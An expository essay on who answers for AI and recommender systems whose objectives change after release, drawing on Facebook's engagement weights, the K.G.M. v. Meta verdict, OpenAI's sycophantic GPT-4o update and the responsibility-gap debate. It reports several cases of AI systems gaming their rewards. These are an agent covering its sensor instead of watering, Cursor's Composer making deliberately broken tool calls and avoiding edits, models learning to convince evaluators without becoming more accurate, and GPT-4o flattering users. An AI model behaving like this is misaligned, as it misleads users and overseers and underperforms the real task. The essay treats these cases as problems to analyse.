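# Accountability for learning systems whose objectives change after deployment, and the limits of auditing designers' intentions

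## What designers intend, what a system is told to pursue, and what it learns

In machine learning, programmers choose a measure of success, supply data, and let an automatic procedure adjust the program until it scores well, instead of writing out its rules themselves. Recommendation feeds, spam filters, chatbots and factory fault detectors are made this way. Many keep changing after release because companies retrain them on users' reactions, alter the measure of success or feed them new data.

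When a bridge fails, investigators can work out who is accountable by comparing it with the drawings and asking the engineers what they intended. This method is harder to apply to a learning system. By its third year of use, the system may differ considerably from the one its makers tested, and the measure of success may have changed several times. Whether the makers' intentions still help hold them to account depends on what has changed.

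### Intent, objective and result

Suppose a newspaper commissions an app that picks stories for each reader. The editors want people to find articles they will be glad to have read. That is the designer intent, meaning what the people who build or commission a system want it to do, as their statements, documents and decisions show. Software cannot measure gladness directly, so the engineers train the app to maximise clicks. The click count is the specified objective, the quantity that training pushes up or down. Suppose the engineers gathered their data during a football World Cup, when most clicks went to football. The app may learn a strong tendency to put football first and keep doing so in the autumn, when readers have lost interest. Putting football first is the learned objective, meaning what the trained system in fact tends to pursue. Clicks are now falling, and the app's preference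 for football serves neither the specified objective nor the editors' intent.

A click is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Training needs a number to compare versions of a model, and intentions are not numbers. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), a paper on the limits of optimisation, puts this formally. Let G be a function that scores how well a model satisfies its developer's intent, and M the function that training actually uses. Developers can compute M but cannot fully write down G, and the paper calls the gap between the two inevitable. Learning M from human ratings does not close the gap, because the learned M is still only an approximation. "Inevitable" looks too strong for a narrow task like winning at chess, but it seems right for a goal like "worth reading".

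*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reports a 2022 classification of how proxies go wrong: a proxy can give the right properties the wrong weights, measure different properties from the ones that matter, or measure the right ones over too narrow a range of cases. The newspaper would make the last mistake if it surveyed only subscribers about readers' satisfaction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, add that people often build their beliefs about how to reach a goal into the reward, the score that training raises. In their simple example, confusing means with ends even slightly produces a system that performs badly on the true goal.

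Experiments have shown that a specified objective can fail to capture what designers intend, and that a system can learn something other than the specified objective. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes an example of the first failure, in which researchers rewarded an agent for keeping the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes low. The agent learned to put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes another, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right but did not make them more accurate. In both cases, training produced the behavior that the proxy objective rewarded. The same report also gives an example of the second failure. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored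 it and went to the old spot. Rewarding the coin was appropriate, but the training levels gave no way to tell "reach the coin" from "reach this place".

That kind of failure, goal misgeneralisation, is hard to detect because the system stays competent, and it is also hard to document. Designers can record what they intended, and the specified objective is in the code, but the learned objective is not written down anywhere, so testers have to infer it from the system's behaviour.

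### How training changes a model

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, consists of many connected units. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in an AI news outlet, explains that each connection has a number, its weight, which controls how strongly one unit affects another. The weights start out random and training adjusts them. Together, the adjustable numbers are the model's parameters. One step of training looks like this:

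$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta \, \nabla J_t(\theta_t)$$

Here θ<sub>t</sub> stands for all the parameters at step t, and J<sub>t</sub> for the objective in force at that step, measured on the data at hand. The symbol ∇J<sub>t</sub> gives the direction in which a small change of the parameters would raise the objective fastest, and η is a small number that sets the length of the step. In words: the new parameters equal the old parameters plus a small step that improves the current objective. (Where the objective is an error to reduce, the plus becomes a minus.)

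The formula does not depend on whether the model has been released. The operator can freeze the model by stopping the updates or let it keep learning while people use it. Staff can also replace the objective J between updates without resetting the parameters, so a model may still reflect the effects of an objective that its makers dropped long ago.

What a system learns also depends on the order of its training data. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes a language model trained on twenty facts one at a time, with each update acting on weights that earlier updates had already altered. An investigator who wants to reconstruct a model therefore needs the training rule, the starting parameters, and the data in sequence.

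### Five kinds of change after release

In-service learning is the automatic updating of a system from data it meets in use, without a person approving each new version. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026) describes how this works in a recommender, a system that picks items to show each user. A processing system groups user actions into sessions, and a trainer turns the sessions into parameter updates. The machines that serve users fetch a new model every ten minutes, and the median delay between a user's action and a live model that has learned from it is 45 minutes. At that pace the system can go through 144 versions a day, too many for people to review individually. People decide to build the loop and choose its objective, but nobody decides on a particular update. The normal record is a set of event logs and saved copies of the parameters. If the operator keeps them, they can show which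 model was live at a given time, but they contain no reasons for the model's state because nobody chose it.

A person does decide to re-weight or add a reward term. OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings in its April 2025 update of the chatbot model GPT-4o. In ordinary software practice, such a change leaves a dated edit to code or settings with a name attached, and test results from before and after, but a written reason is optional.

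*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes such changes at Cursor, a company that makes a code editor. Cursor turns users' reactions to its coding model, Composer, into rewards and retrains the model on them. At first the company threw out training examples in which Composer had made an invalid call to a tool, such as a malformed command to read a file. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward. Staff then counted broken calls as failures. Later the model increasingly asked clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalised for code it didn't write. When monitoring showed the rate of edits falling, staff changed the reward again.

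Changing a system's instructions or adding to its stored memory does not change its parameters. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) therefore does not count it as learning when a chatbot recalls a user's name, because the chatbot is only looking up text. Staff usually write the standing instructions, whereas memories can accumulate from conversations without much deliberate choice by anyone. Both are stored as text, which a person can read and delete. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?*, a newsletter article, counts memory and revised instructions as a form of continual learning and notes that a person often approves the revisions. This disagreement over the word "learning" is minor, but it explains why writers can differ on whether chatbots learn in use.

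A deployed model can perform worse over time without being changed, because the conditions around it change. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of maintenance data from the manufacturer Bosch, covering 25 product configurations. A model trained on the early configurations eventually has to make predictions about products that were not in its training data. Someone decides to launch the new product, and someone leaves the model as it is. Because the model file is identical to the one that passed its tests, the only trace is a decline in results, which is visible only if someone measures them. Methods that learned new configurations while preserving performance on old ones cut cost-related indicators by more than 40 percent compared with the alternatives Feuerriegel tried. But factories often cannot keep all their old sensor data, and when they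 discard it, they lose part of the evidence for why a model behaves as it does.

Feedback loops arise when a system's outputs alter the data it later learns from. *TAGR* (2026) describes an advertising system at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, which serves more than 400 million people a day. The system selects advertisements, users react, and the reactions become training data for the next selection. Users cannot react to advertisements they never saw, so an early bias in selection can reinforce itself. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from user satisfaction. People who object to a refusal mostly have honest reasons, and over thousands of exchanges the assistant refuses less and less, with no attacker involved. No one chooses this drift. The logs may record every item shown and every response, but not how people would have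 responded to something else.

### How far deployed systems update themselves

As of late 2026, whether a system keeps learning after deployment differs sharply by type of product. Large recommenders do. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) treats continuous updating as normal because accuracy decays quickly without it. The recommender that *Gryphon-v2* (2026) tested on live traffic received a new model every ten minutes and typically ran on events less than an hour old.

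The big chatbots mostly change through releases. Transformer explains that a thumbs-up in a conversation does not change the model's weights; developers collect feedback, train a new version, test it and release it. But releases are frequent. Last Week in AI (2026) reported at the end of September that OpenAI and Anthropic had released several models within weeks of each other, with GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol only a week apart. Users must partly trust that the weights stay fixed between releases, because companies disclose little about how often they update the model behind a name, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative acknowledges.

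Cursor sits in between. It can ship a new version of Composer every five hours, after tests for regressions, and Jackson and colleagues do not say whether a person or a script gives the final approval. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* says that Cursor's other model, Tab, uses more than 400 million requests a day to learn which suggested edits users accept. All those requests serve one shared objective, and the essay's writer had not seen a model learn different things for different users. The practice is even newer among business customers. Denton (2026), in *Bringing Continual Learning into Enterprises*, says that many firms hand over a single batch of past records, while some are starting to update models as they serve customers. Denton works for a company that sells this kind of training, so the talk is more likely to overstate demand than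 understate it.

Developers hesitate to update a model in use partly because new training tends to overwrite old learning, which can include the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of such an update is the loss of the model's certification. Benchmark reports, reviews by testers who try to make the model misbehave, and outside approvals all refer to one exact set of weights, so they no longer describe the model in use once its weights change.

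### Answering for the result

Accountability is a relationship in which someone must explain and justify their conduct to a body that can judge it and impose consequences. *Accountability in Computer Systems* (Kroll, 2020) stresses that accountability depends on records of how people built a system and how it ran. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) adds that the parties must roughly agree on who owes an account to whom, for what, and by what standard.

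Responsibility is the link between a person and an outcome that makes praise or blame fitting. On one view that Lechterman discusses, people can be accountable without being responsible, because they may have to answer for what their subordinate, pet or machine did even when they are not to blame for it. Liability is the legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty, and depending on the law it may not require fault. An audit is a structured check of a system, its records or its makers against a stated standard, which has to come from outside the audit. Its findings can give facts to whoever judges the case.

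When people assign blame, they judge the same act differently depending on the intention behind it. Someone who treads on a stranger's foot by accident owes an apology, but someone who does it on purpose has committed a small assault. The intention makes the act attributable to the person and is some evidence of what they will do next. Carelessness lies between the two, since people also blame each other for harm they didn't intend but should have foreseen. If a machine has no intentions in the relevant sense, people look instead to the intentions of its designers. Where no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility either, philosophers speak of a responsibility gap.

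Even when software does not learn, knowing its designers' intentions may not settle who is accountable for a failure. Kroll describes the 1996 loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket and its satellite, together worth about $370 million. A software routine that kept the rocket balanced on the ground crashed 37 seconds after launch. Engineers had left it running past lift-off in case of a brief delay. That purpose explained why the routine was still running, but not who should have caught the danger. The inquiry spread responsibility over programmers, designers, test engineers and managers without holding any individual directly responsible.

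An inquiry into a system that does learn should ask what changed, who decided on the change, what record was left, and whether knowing the designers' intentions would settle who answers for the result. In the case of Composer's broken tool calls, automatic updates changed the model's behaviour, and staff then changed the reward. Nobody decided that the model should make broken calls, although somebody had decided to discard the examples that contained them. Cursor published an account of the flaw and the repair, which is more than most companies do. Cursor wanted the model to write useful code both before and after the repair, and knowing that would not help a customer with a complaint work out who should have spotted the loophole.

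## Two online services whose objectives were changed while in use

Cursor itself disclosed the loophole in Composer's reward. The public learned how Facebook scored posts only in 2021, when newspapers reported on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had taken from the company. Anyone can now compare those documents with what Facebook announced at the time. OpenAI's two accounts of a chatbot update that went wrong in April 2025 allow a similar comparison. Facebook and OpenAI each changed the objective of a service that hundreds of millions of people were already using, and explained what they wanted from the change.

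### How Facebook scored posts

Facebook's news feed is the scroll of posts that a user sees on opening the app. Each time the user refreshes it, software gives every candidate post a score and sorts the posts accordingly. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, reported that the score adds up many factors, and that the software can use more than 10,000 signals to predict how likely a post is to draw each kind of response. In simplified form:

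$$\text{score} = w_1 p_1 + w_2 p_2 + \dots + w_n p_n$$

Each p is the predicted chance that the user will respond in a particular way, such as by commenting, and each w is the weight Facebook gives to that response. The predictions come from machine learning. Staff choose the weights, so they can change the specified objective of the whole feed by editing a number.

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. Mosseri (2018), then head of the news feed, announced the change in *Bringing People Closer Together*. Posts that start a back-and-forth discussion would rise, and posts from friends and family would come ahead of those from publishers and businesses. Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait", posts that goad people into commenting. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reported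 that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as a sacrifice because he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. He cited research that passively watching video was worse for well-being than interacting with other people.

Staff also discussed a less public motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, people were posting less about their own lives, and the company feared they might eventually stop using Facebook. Metz, in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, dates the plan for the new metric to that December, when the company was looking at charts of the decline. In an internal training video that Hagey and Horwitz describe, one employee gave both reasons, saying that Facebook had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them. Both motives may well have been sincere,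 but they would support different decisions about a change that increased comments and made the feed worse.

The internal point system gave a like one point. A reaction (an emoji such as "love" or "angry"), a reshare without text or a reply to an invitation earned five. A significant comment, message or reshare earned 30, as did an RSVP. Multipliers then adjusted the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. The system counted replies whether or not people enjoyed the exchange, so a quarrel could score as high as a friendly conversation.

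Facebook gave reactions extra weight in 2017, before the MSI change, reasoning that choosing an emoji takes more effort than tapping "like" and signals a stronger impression. That year the company told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes". Merrill and Oremus traced the actual weights, which the table gives as multiples of a like.

| From | "Love" and "sad" | "Angry" |
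|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 2 | 0 |

Staff also adjusted weights other than those for reactions. Until the 2020 revision, a comment of a single full stop counted as much as 15 likes, and people used such comments to push posts up the feed. Live video could count for as much as 600 times the normal weight, until Facebook capped it at 60 after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021. Merrill and Oremus write that the company habitually set very high weights on new features it wanted people to adopt. Promoting a product was a third purpose, and it has little to do with either well-being or friendship.

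### What Facebook's own researchers found

When Facebook was weighting reactions, one employee warned that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague replied that this was possible. In the summer of 2018 data scientists repeatedly surveyed users, and many said their feeds had got worse. That autumn Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive material. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post about white people that had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, since BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen 13 percent in the first half of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took up his complaint and concluded in a memo that the approach had "unhealthy side effects" on politics and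 news.

Part of the problem was that publishers and politicians had adapted to the score. Facebook researchers wrote in April 2019 that one Polish party's social media team estimated it had shifted its posts from an even split of positive and negative to 80 percent negative, explicitly because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told them that harsh attacks got the most engagement. These are the parties' own accounts, and parties have reason to blame Facebook for their own conduct. But in these accounts, the weights changed what people wrote, and the feed then ranked the new writing. The designers could not have discovered that mechanism from their formula alone. Nieman Lab (2021) cites an outside report from 2019 that also found the change pushing up articles on abortion, religion and guns.

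Press coverage concentrated on the angry emoji, but Reason (2021) objected that "love" had carried the same weight and drew far more clicks. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "like" 63 billion times a week, "love" 11 billion times and "angry" 429 million times. If love and anger each count for five points, anger supplies less than 2 percent of the points from those three buttons, so Facebook did not build a feed that ran mainly on anger. But the company's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were "much more frequent" on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news, and the extra weight mattered on those posts.

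The change also did some of what its makers had promised. Time spent on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to one memo, users found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. In tests in August 2018, the ranking slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. Andy Stone, a company spokesman, said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, many of which had been growing for decades. He was surely right, but the researchers had made the narrower claim that the change made the feed angrier.

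Facebook's handling of repairs proposed by its own teams reveals more about the company's priorities than the announcement does. In 2019 staff proposed cutting the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. Managers dropped the plan at the last minute because they did not want to treat different emotions differently. Other staff worked on "downstream MSI", a boost for posts that the software predicted would keep drawing comments and shares as people reshared them. In early tests, removing the boost from civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed removing the boost more widely. She wrote in an April 2020 memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

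Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for valuable contact between people. By 2020, its chief executive was using MSI to decide whether to accept a fix to MSI itself. Any fix that worked by discouraging heated comment threads would lower MSI, and so would look harmful by that measure.

At least one of Facebook's safeguards failed for a reason unrelated to anyone's motives. When the software judged a post harmful, it could halve the post's score. The average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit and that a few posts had reached a billion. Halving a score that high still left the post at the top of the feed. An auditor who asked whether Facebook intended to demote harmful posts would have been told, truthfully, that it did.

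When Facebook finally set the weight of "angry" to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. Facebook changed other signals in the same revision, so the effect of the emoji alone is unknown. Still, the steady activity suggests that the trade-off managers had worried about was small or absent. James Barnes, who left the company in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that Facebook had hoped to bring people closer together and had not understood how the change might backfire. His account is believable for January 2018, but it does not explain Facebook's conduct in April 2020, by which time its staff had told its chief executive what the ranking was doing.

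### K.G.M. v. Meta

The lawsuit *K.G.M. v. Meta* was about Instagram, which Meta also owns, and Google's YouTube, so the jury did not rule on Facebook's point system. But the jurors had to decide what a company owes people harmed by the way it built its product, and they saw some of the company's internal goals.

The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in the press, said she had become addicted to social media as a child and that this had worsened her mental health. Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Pivot in Addiction Trial to Accuser’s History* reports her testimony that she began using Instagram at nine without her mother's knowledge. She sued for negligence and failure to warn. TikTok and Snap, also defendants, settled before the trial.

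Her lawyers first had to get past Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 US law that shields online services from liability for what other people post on them. Judge Carolyn Kuhl, who oversees thousands of such cases in California, ruled in Los Angeles Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023) that a company can be liable for its platform's design but not for publishing other people's content, and she kept to that distinction afterwards. Law.com's *Judge Permits 10 Plaintiffs' Experts to Testify in Social Media Addiction Cases* (2025) quotes her view that liability can arise from "a feature or activity that was part of the design or operation" of the platform.

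Meta argued that infinite scroll, a feed with no end, had merely led Kaley to watch content, and that any harm came from the content. The Los Angeles Superior Court (2025) rejected this as a reason to stop the case in its order of 5 November 2025. Kuhl wrote that a feature that drives someone to keep watching can itself do harm, even if what the person watches is harmful too. Kaley had testified that infinite scroll hurt her and that YouTube's autoplay, which starts the next video by itself, had contributed to her addiction. Meta also invoked the First Amendment, saying that the claims attacked its choices about how to present other people's speech. Kuhl answered that endless scroll is unlike a publisher choosing what to put in a collection, because it works on users regardless of what the posts contain. She left the jury to decide, as a question of fact, whether features or content had caused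 Kaley's harm.

The line between design and publishing is clear for autoplay but much less clear for a ranking formula. Giving extra points for angry reactions changes which posts people see, and the harm depends on what those posts contain. A company could call this publishing. A plaintiff could reply that the formula counts clicks regardless of what the posts say, which makes it look like design. Meta asked for a ruling that claims over recommended content fail under Section 230 or the First Amendment, but Kuhl refused on procedural grounds because the ruling would not have disposed of a whole claim. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) notes that a federal appeals court held in a case against TikTok that a curated feed is the platform's own expression, which would take it outside Section 230, and that other appeals courts disagree.

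On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies negligent. According to MLex, the jurors found that the companies knew or should have known that their apps were likely to be dangerous to minors, and that they had not warned adequately. The Daily Journal reported that the vote was ten to two on negligence and nine to three on damages. The jury awarded Kaley $3 million for her losses, 70 percent from Meta and 30 percent from Google. It added $3 million in punitive damages, $2.1 million from Meta and $900,000 from Google. Meta's total was $4.2 million, about what Facebook took in every 26 minutes in 2020. The companies have more reason to worry about the thousands of similar claims still pending.

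Punitive damages required a further finding. On the *Verdict Form*, the jurors answered yes for both companies when asked whether Kaley had proved "by clear and convincing evidence" that each acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". That standard is higher than the ordinary civil one, which requires only that a claim be more likely true than not. Under California's Civil Code, malice includes not only wanting to hurt someone but also despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. Because the form put all three terms into one question, the answers do not show which the jurors had in mind, and the jurors need not have believed that anybody at Meta wished Kaley harm.

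Most of the evidence of intent came from the companies' own files. Kaley's lawyer, Mark Lanier, showed jurors an email saying that Zuckerberg had made teenagers the company's top priority for 2017. MLex reports that an attached slide deck listed time spent as a "top line goal" and "under 13s" as a "big bet", though Instagram's minimum age is 13. Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) quotes a 2018 internal document: "If we wanna win big with teens, we must bring them in as tweens." Axios' *Zuckerberg faces families in court over Meta's social media harm accusations* (2026) reports that in a 2015 email, Zuckerberg said his goal for the following year was to increase time spent by 12 percent.

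Zuckerberg testified that the company no longer had goals for time spent. But Lanier also had a 2022 document of "milestones" in which Instagram's average use would rise from 40 minutes in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. Zuckerberg denied that the milestones were goals and, according to KQ2, described them as results the company would expect if it did its job well. Arguing over the word "goal" achieves little, because a team that expects 46 minutes and checks its progress against that figure has a reason to keep the features that produce it.

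Other evidence concerned what Meta knew. Experts the company had hired said that filters imitating cosmetic surgery contributed to body-image problems among girls. Zuckerberg kept the filters, and WYSU (2026) reports that he called removing them "paternalistic". In court he defended the decision as a balance, since the company let people use the filters but did not recommend them. That position is coherent, and some people would share it, but in defending the decision this way, he also conceded that he had heard the warning and chosen to keep the filters. The Markup's *‘We’re basically pushers’* (2026) reports a more damaging message from the pre-trial filings, in which a Meta researcher allegedly told a colleague that Instagram "is a drug".

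Meta disputed causation, saying that teenage mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", and its lawyers spent much of their case on Kaley's history. Google said that YouTube is a streaming platform, not a social media site. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) reports that Meta filed its notice of appeal in early July and that Google planned to follow. Both were appealing by 15 July, according to KFBK News Radio's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026). The verdict depends on the distinction between publishing and design, which the higher court may still change.

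Two other proceedings centred on Meta's public statements. A day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its platforms, according to Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026). In a consumer protection case, a company's claim that it cares about safety can itself be the alleged violation. In August, during a federal trial over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors, Meta agreed to pay a group of states up to $17.1 billion and to change Facebook and Instagram, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. Meta settled before Zuckerberg could testify, as Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) noted, and so avoided a second jury's verdict on its internal records.

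### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's case lasted days, while Facebook's lasted years. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company released a new version of GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it told people what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, went along with their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. Staff responded late on Sunday 27 April by rewriting the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

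The update was an ordinary release that people approved, not something the model learned while in use. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of its two post-mortems, describes the training. The company takes a model already trained on a large body of text and trains it on examples of ideal answers. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to prompts, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals measure qualities such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The choice of signals and their relative weights shape how the final model behaves.

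For the April version, staff added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. This was reasonable to try because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. In an early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the new signal, together with changes to memory and the use of fresher data, had weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. OpenAI's first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had given a simpler explanation, that the update relied too heavily on short-term feedback. The later explanation is more plausible because it shows how staff could test each change and still miss the combined effect, though it also makes the fault harder to attribute to any one decision.

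OpenAI checked the model in several ways before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the responses of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Several worried about its tone and style, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for it either, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

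Unsurprisingly, the A/B test missed the problem. It counted thumbs-up ratings and user preferences, and staff had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings. Judging a system by much the same measure used to train it tends to confirm whatever the training did. Of the checks OpenAI describes, the testers' unease depended least on that measure. The company had to weigh good test results against a vague complaint from experienced staff, and it chose to launch, which it later described as "the wrong call."

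Before the update, OpenAI's public Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. This statement of the designers' intentions gave critics a standard for judging the new version, but no evidence of whether it met that standard. OpenAI conceded that stating its goals "isn't enough" without strong tests behind them.

The company then said it would treat behaviour such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and the A/B results looked good. It was adding sycophancy tests to the release process, giving more weight to expert testers, and planning a trial phase for volunteers before some releases. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations, since it had not announced this update in advance or said enough about it in the release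 notes. According to the first post, staff were also revising how they used feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That is a better proxy than an instant thumbs-up, but it is still a proxy, because people can be satisfied for a long time with a friend who never contradicts them.

### A worked example of the reward weights

OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals, so the numbers below are invented. They show how adding a sensible signal can reverse a model's preference.

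Suppose a user asks whether to leave a steady job to sell hand-painted umbrellas. The model produces two candidate answers. Answer A points out that the user has no savings and no customers. Answer B calls the plan bold and inspiring. The primary reward, P, rates accuracy and helpfulness. The second reward, U, predicts how likely the user is to give a thumbs-up.

| | Primary reward P | User reward U |
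|---|---|---|
| Answer A (candid) | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Answer B (flattering) | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The total reward is R = P + wU, where w is the weight that staff give to the users' ratings. With w at zero, A wins by 0.8 to 0.6. The two answers tie when

$$0.8 + 0.4w = 0.6 + 0.9w, \quad \text{so} \quad w = \frac{0.8 - 0.6}{0.9 - 0.4} = 0.4$$

At a weight of 0.3, A scores 0.92 and B 0.87, so training pushes the model towards candour. At 0.5, A scores 1.00 and B 1.05, so training pushes it towards flattery. The primary reward is unchanged and still favours A by the same margin, but that margin is no longer large enough to put A ahead. This is one way to understand OpenAI's remark that the changes weakened the primary reward's influence.

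In the same example, separate tests can miss a combined effect. With w still at 0.3, A leads by 0.05. If two further adjustments to the training each add 0.03 to the flattering answer's score, either one alone leaves A ahead by 0.02, so a tester who tries them separately sees the model still choosing the candid answer. Together, the adjustments put B, the flattering answer, ahead by 0.01.

In practice the tipping point differs from one question to the next, because many more users mind a candid answer about their poetry than one about the boiling point of water. As w rises, the model gives flattering answers on the touchiest subjects first and then on more and more others, so a test set of mostly mathematics and coding questions might not reveal the change. A note in the project file that reads "added user feedback to make the model more helpful" would be equally true at 0.3 and at 0.5, so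 an investigator would need the weight itself and the answers the model gave at that weight.

### Purposes, decisions and known effects

People, not the systems themselves, changed the objectives of both services. Staff at Facebook set the value of a comment at 30 likes, and staff at OpenAI added the thumbs-up reward and approved the release. This makes the two cases easier than a recommender that updates automatically every ten minutes, where nobody decides on any particular version. It also fits part of Hilbert's view, layered intent, on which an AI output combines the intentions of everyone who shaped it. But the staff did not choose the effects. No one at Facebook decided that a Polish political party should turn nasty, and OpenAI's staff wanted a model that did not flatter users.

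The declared purposes did not describe those effects and would have been a poor guide to predicting them. Facebook announced that it would bring people closer together, and OpenAI wanted a personality that felt more intuitive. Even if both statements were honest, the weights might not have served those purposes.

The more useful records document both a known effect and a later decision. Stepanov's memo is the best example, because it has a date, a proposed fix and the chief executive's condition for accepting it. The warnings about beauty filters are similar. OpenAI's equivalent is its admission that some testers had felt something was off before the launch, but this is much weaker evidence of fault, since a vague feeling about tone is not a finding of harm. The companies also acted at different speeds. OpenAI withdrew its model four days after the rollout began. Facebook's data scientists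 confirmed the link between angry reactions and bad content in 2019, but the company did not remove the weight until September 2020.

The K.G.M. jury did see evidence of designers' intentions. The slides about teenagers and time spent record what people inside the company wanted the product to achieve, so such evidence should not be discarded. But the lawyers found this intent in targets and emails, while the company's public statements suggested the opposite. Wanting teenagers to spend more time on an app is also not enough to establish liability, since most entertainment businesses want something similar. The negligence finding rested on what the companies knew or should have known about the danger, and on their failure to warn.

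Access to the records is also uneven. A whistleblower revealed Facebook's weights, and a lawsuit put Instagram's targets before a jury. OpenAI deserves some credit for volunteering its account within a week, but it chose what to include. Neither of its posts gives the weight of the thumbs-up signal, reproduces what the testers wrote or names the person who approved the launch. Researchers have proposed reward reports, which developers would update as they change a system's objective. Without something like them, a user harmed by the April version of GPT-4o would probably have to go to court for the missing details, as Kaley's lawyers did for Meta's slides.

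## Whether responsibility can follow designers' intentions

Philosophers were debating whether people who build learning systems are responsible for harm they did not choose long before the Facebook and OpenAI cases became public. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that it is unfair to hold the makers of machines that learn in use responsible for everything those machines do. The philosopher John Danaher called it "an obscure article in an obscure journal", according to The Irish Times (2023), but it started a debate that continues today. In October 2026, Hilbert reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the journal PNAS, arguing that human intentions shape every output of a learning system and that courts can divide responsibility among the people who had those intentions.

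### The responsibility gap

Matthias begins with ordinary machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is responsible. The operating manual marks the boundary, because the operator learns from it what to expect and so gains control of the machine. The same rule applies to a candle, even though its manual is unwritten. Someone who burns down a house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

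No manual can list everything that a learning machine will do. The argument runs as follows:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
2. A machine that learns in use changes its own rules of behaviour after delivery, in response to surroundings that its maker neither chose nor sees.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict or control what it does in a particular situation.
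4. Its operator often cannot do so either, because the machine is too fast to supervise or has information that the operator lacks.
5. So some of its actions cause harm for which no person is responsible.

Matthias defends premises 2 and 3 by describing how programmers lost control in stages. The programmer of a conventional program writes every instruction and can find and fix every error. An expert system, which draws conclusions from stored rules, may combine them in ways its programmer did not follow, but anyone can still read the rules. A neural network has only weights, so people must infer from its behaviour what it has learned. If it also learns in use, those inferences go out of date. Because it learns by trial and error, its makers have to let it make some mistakes, and a mistake is no longer proof of a defect.

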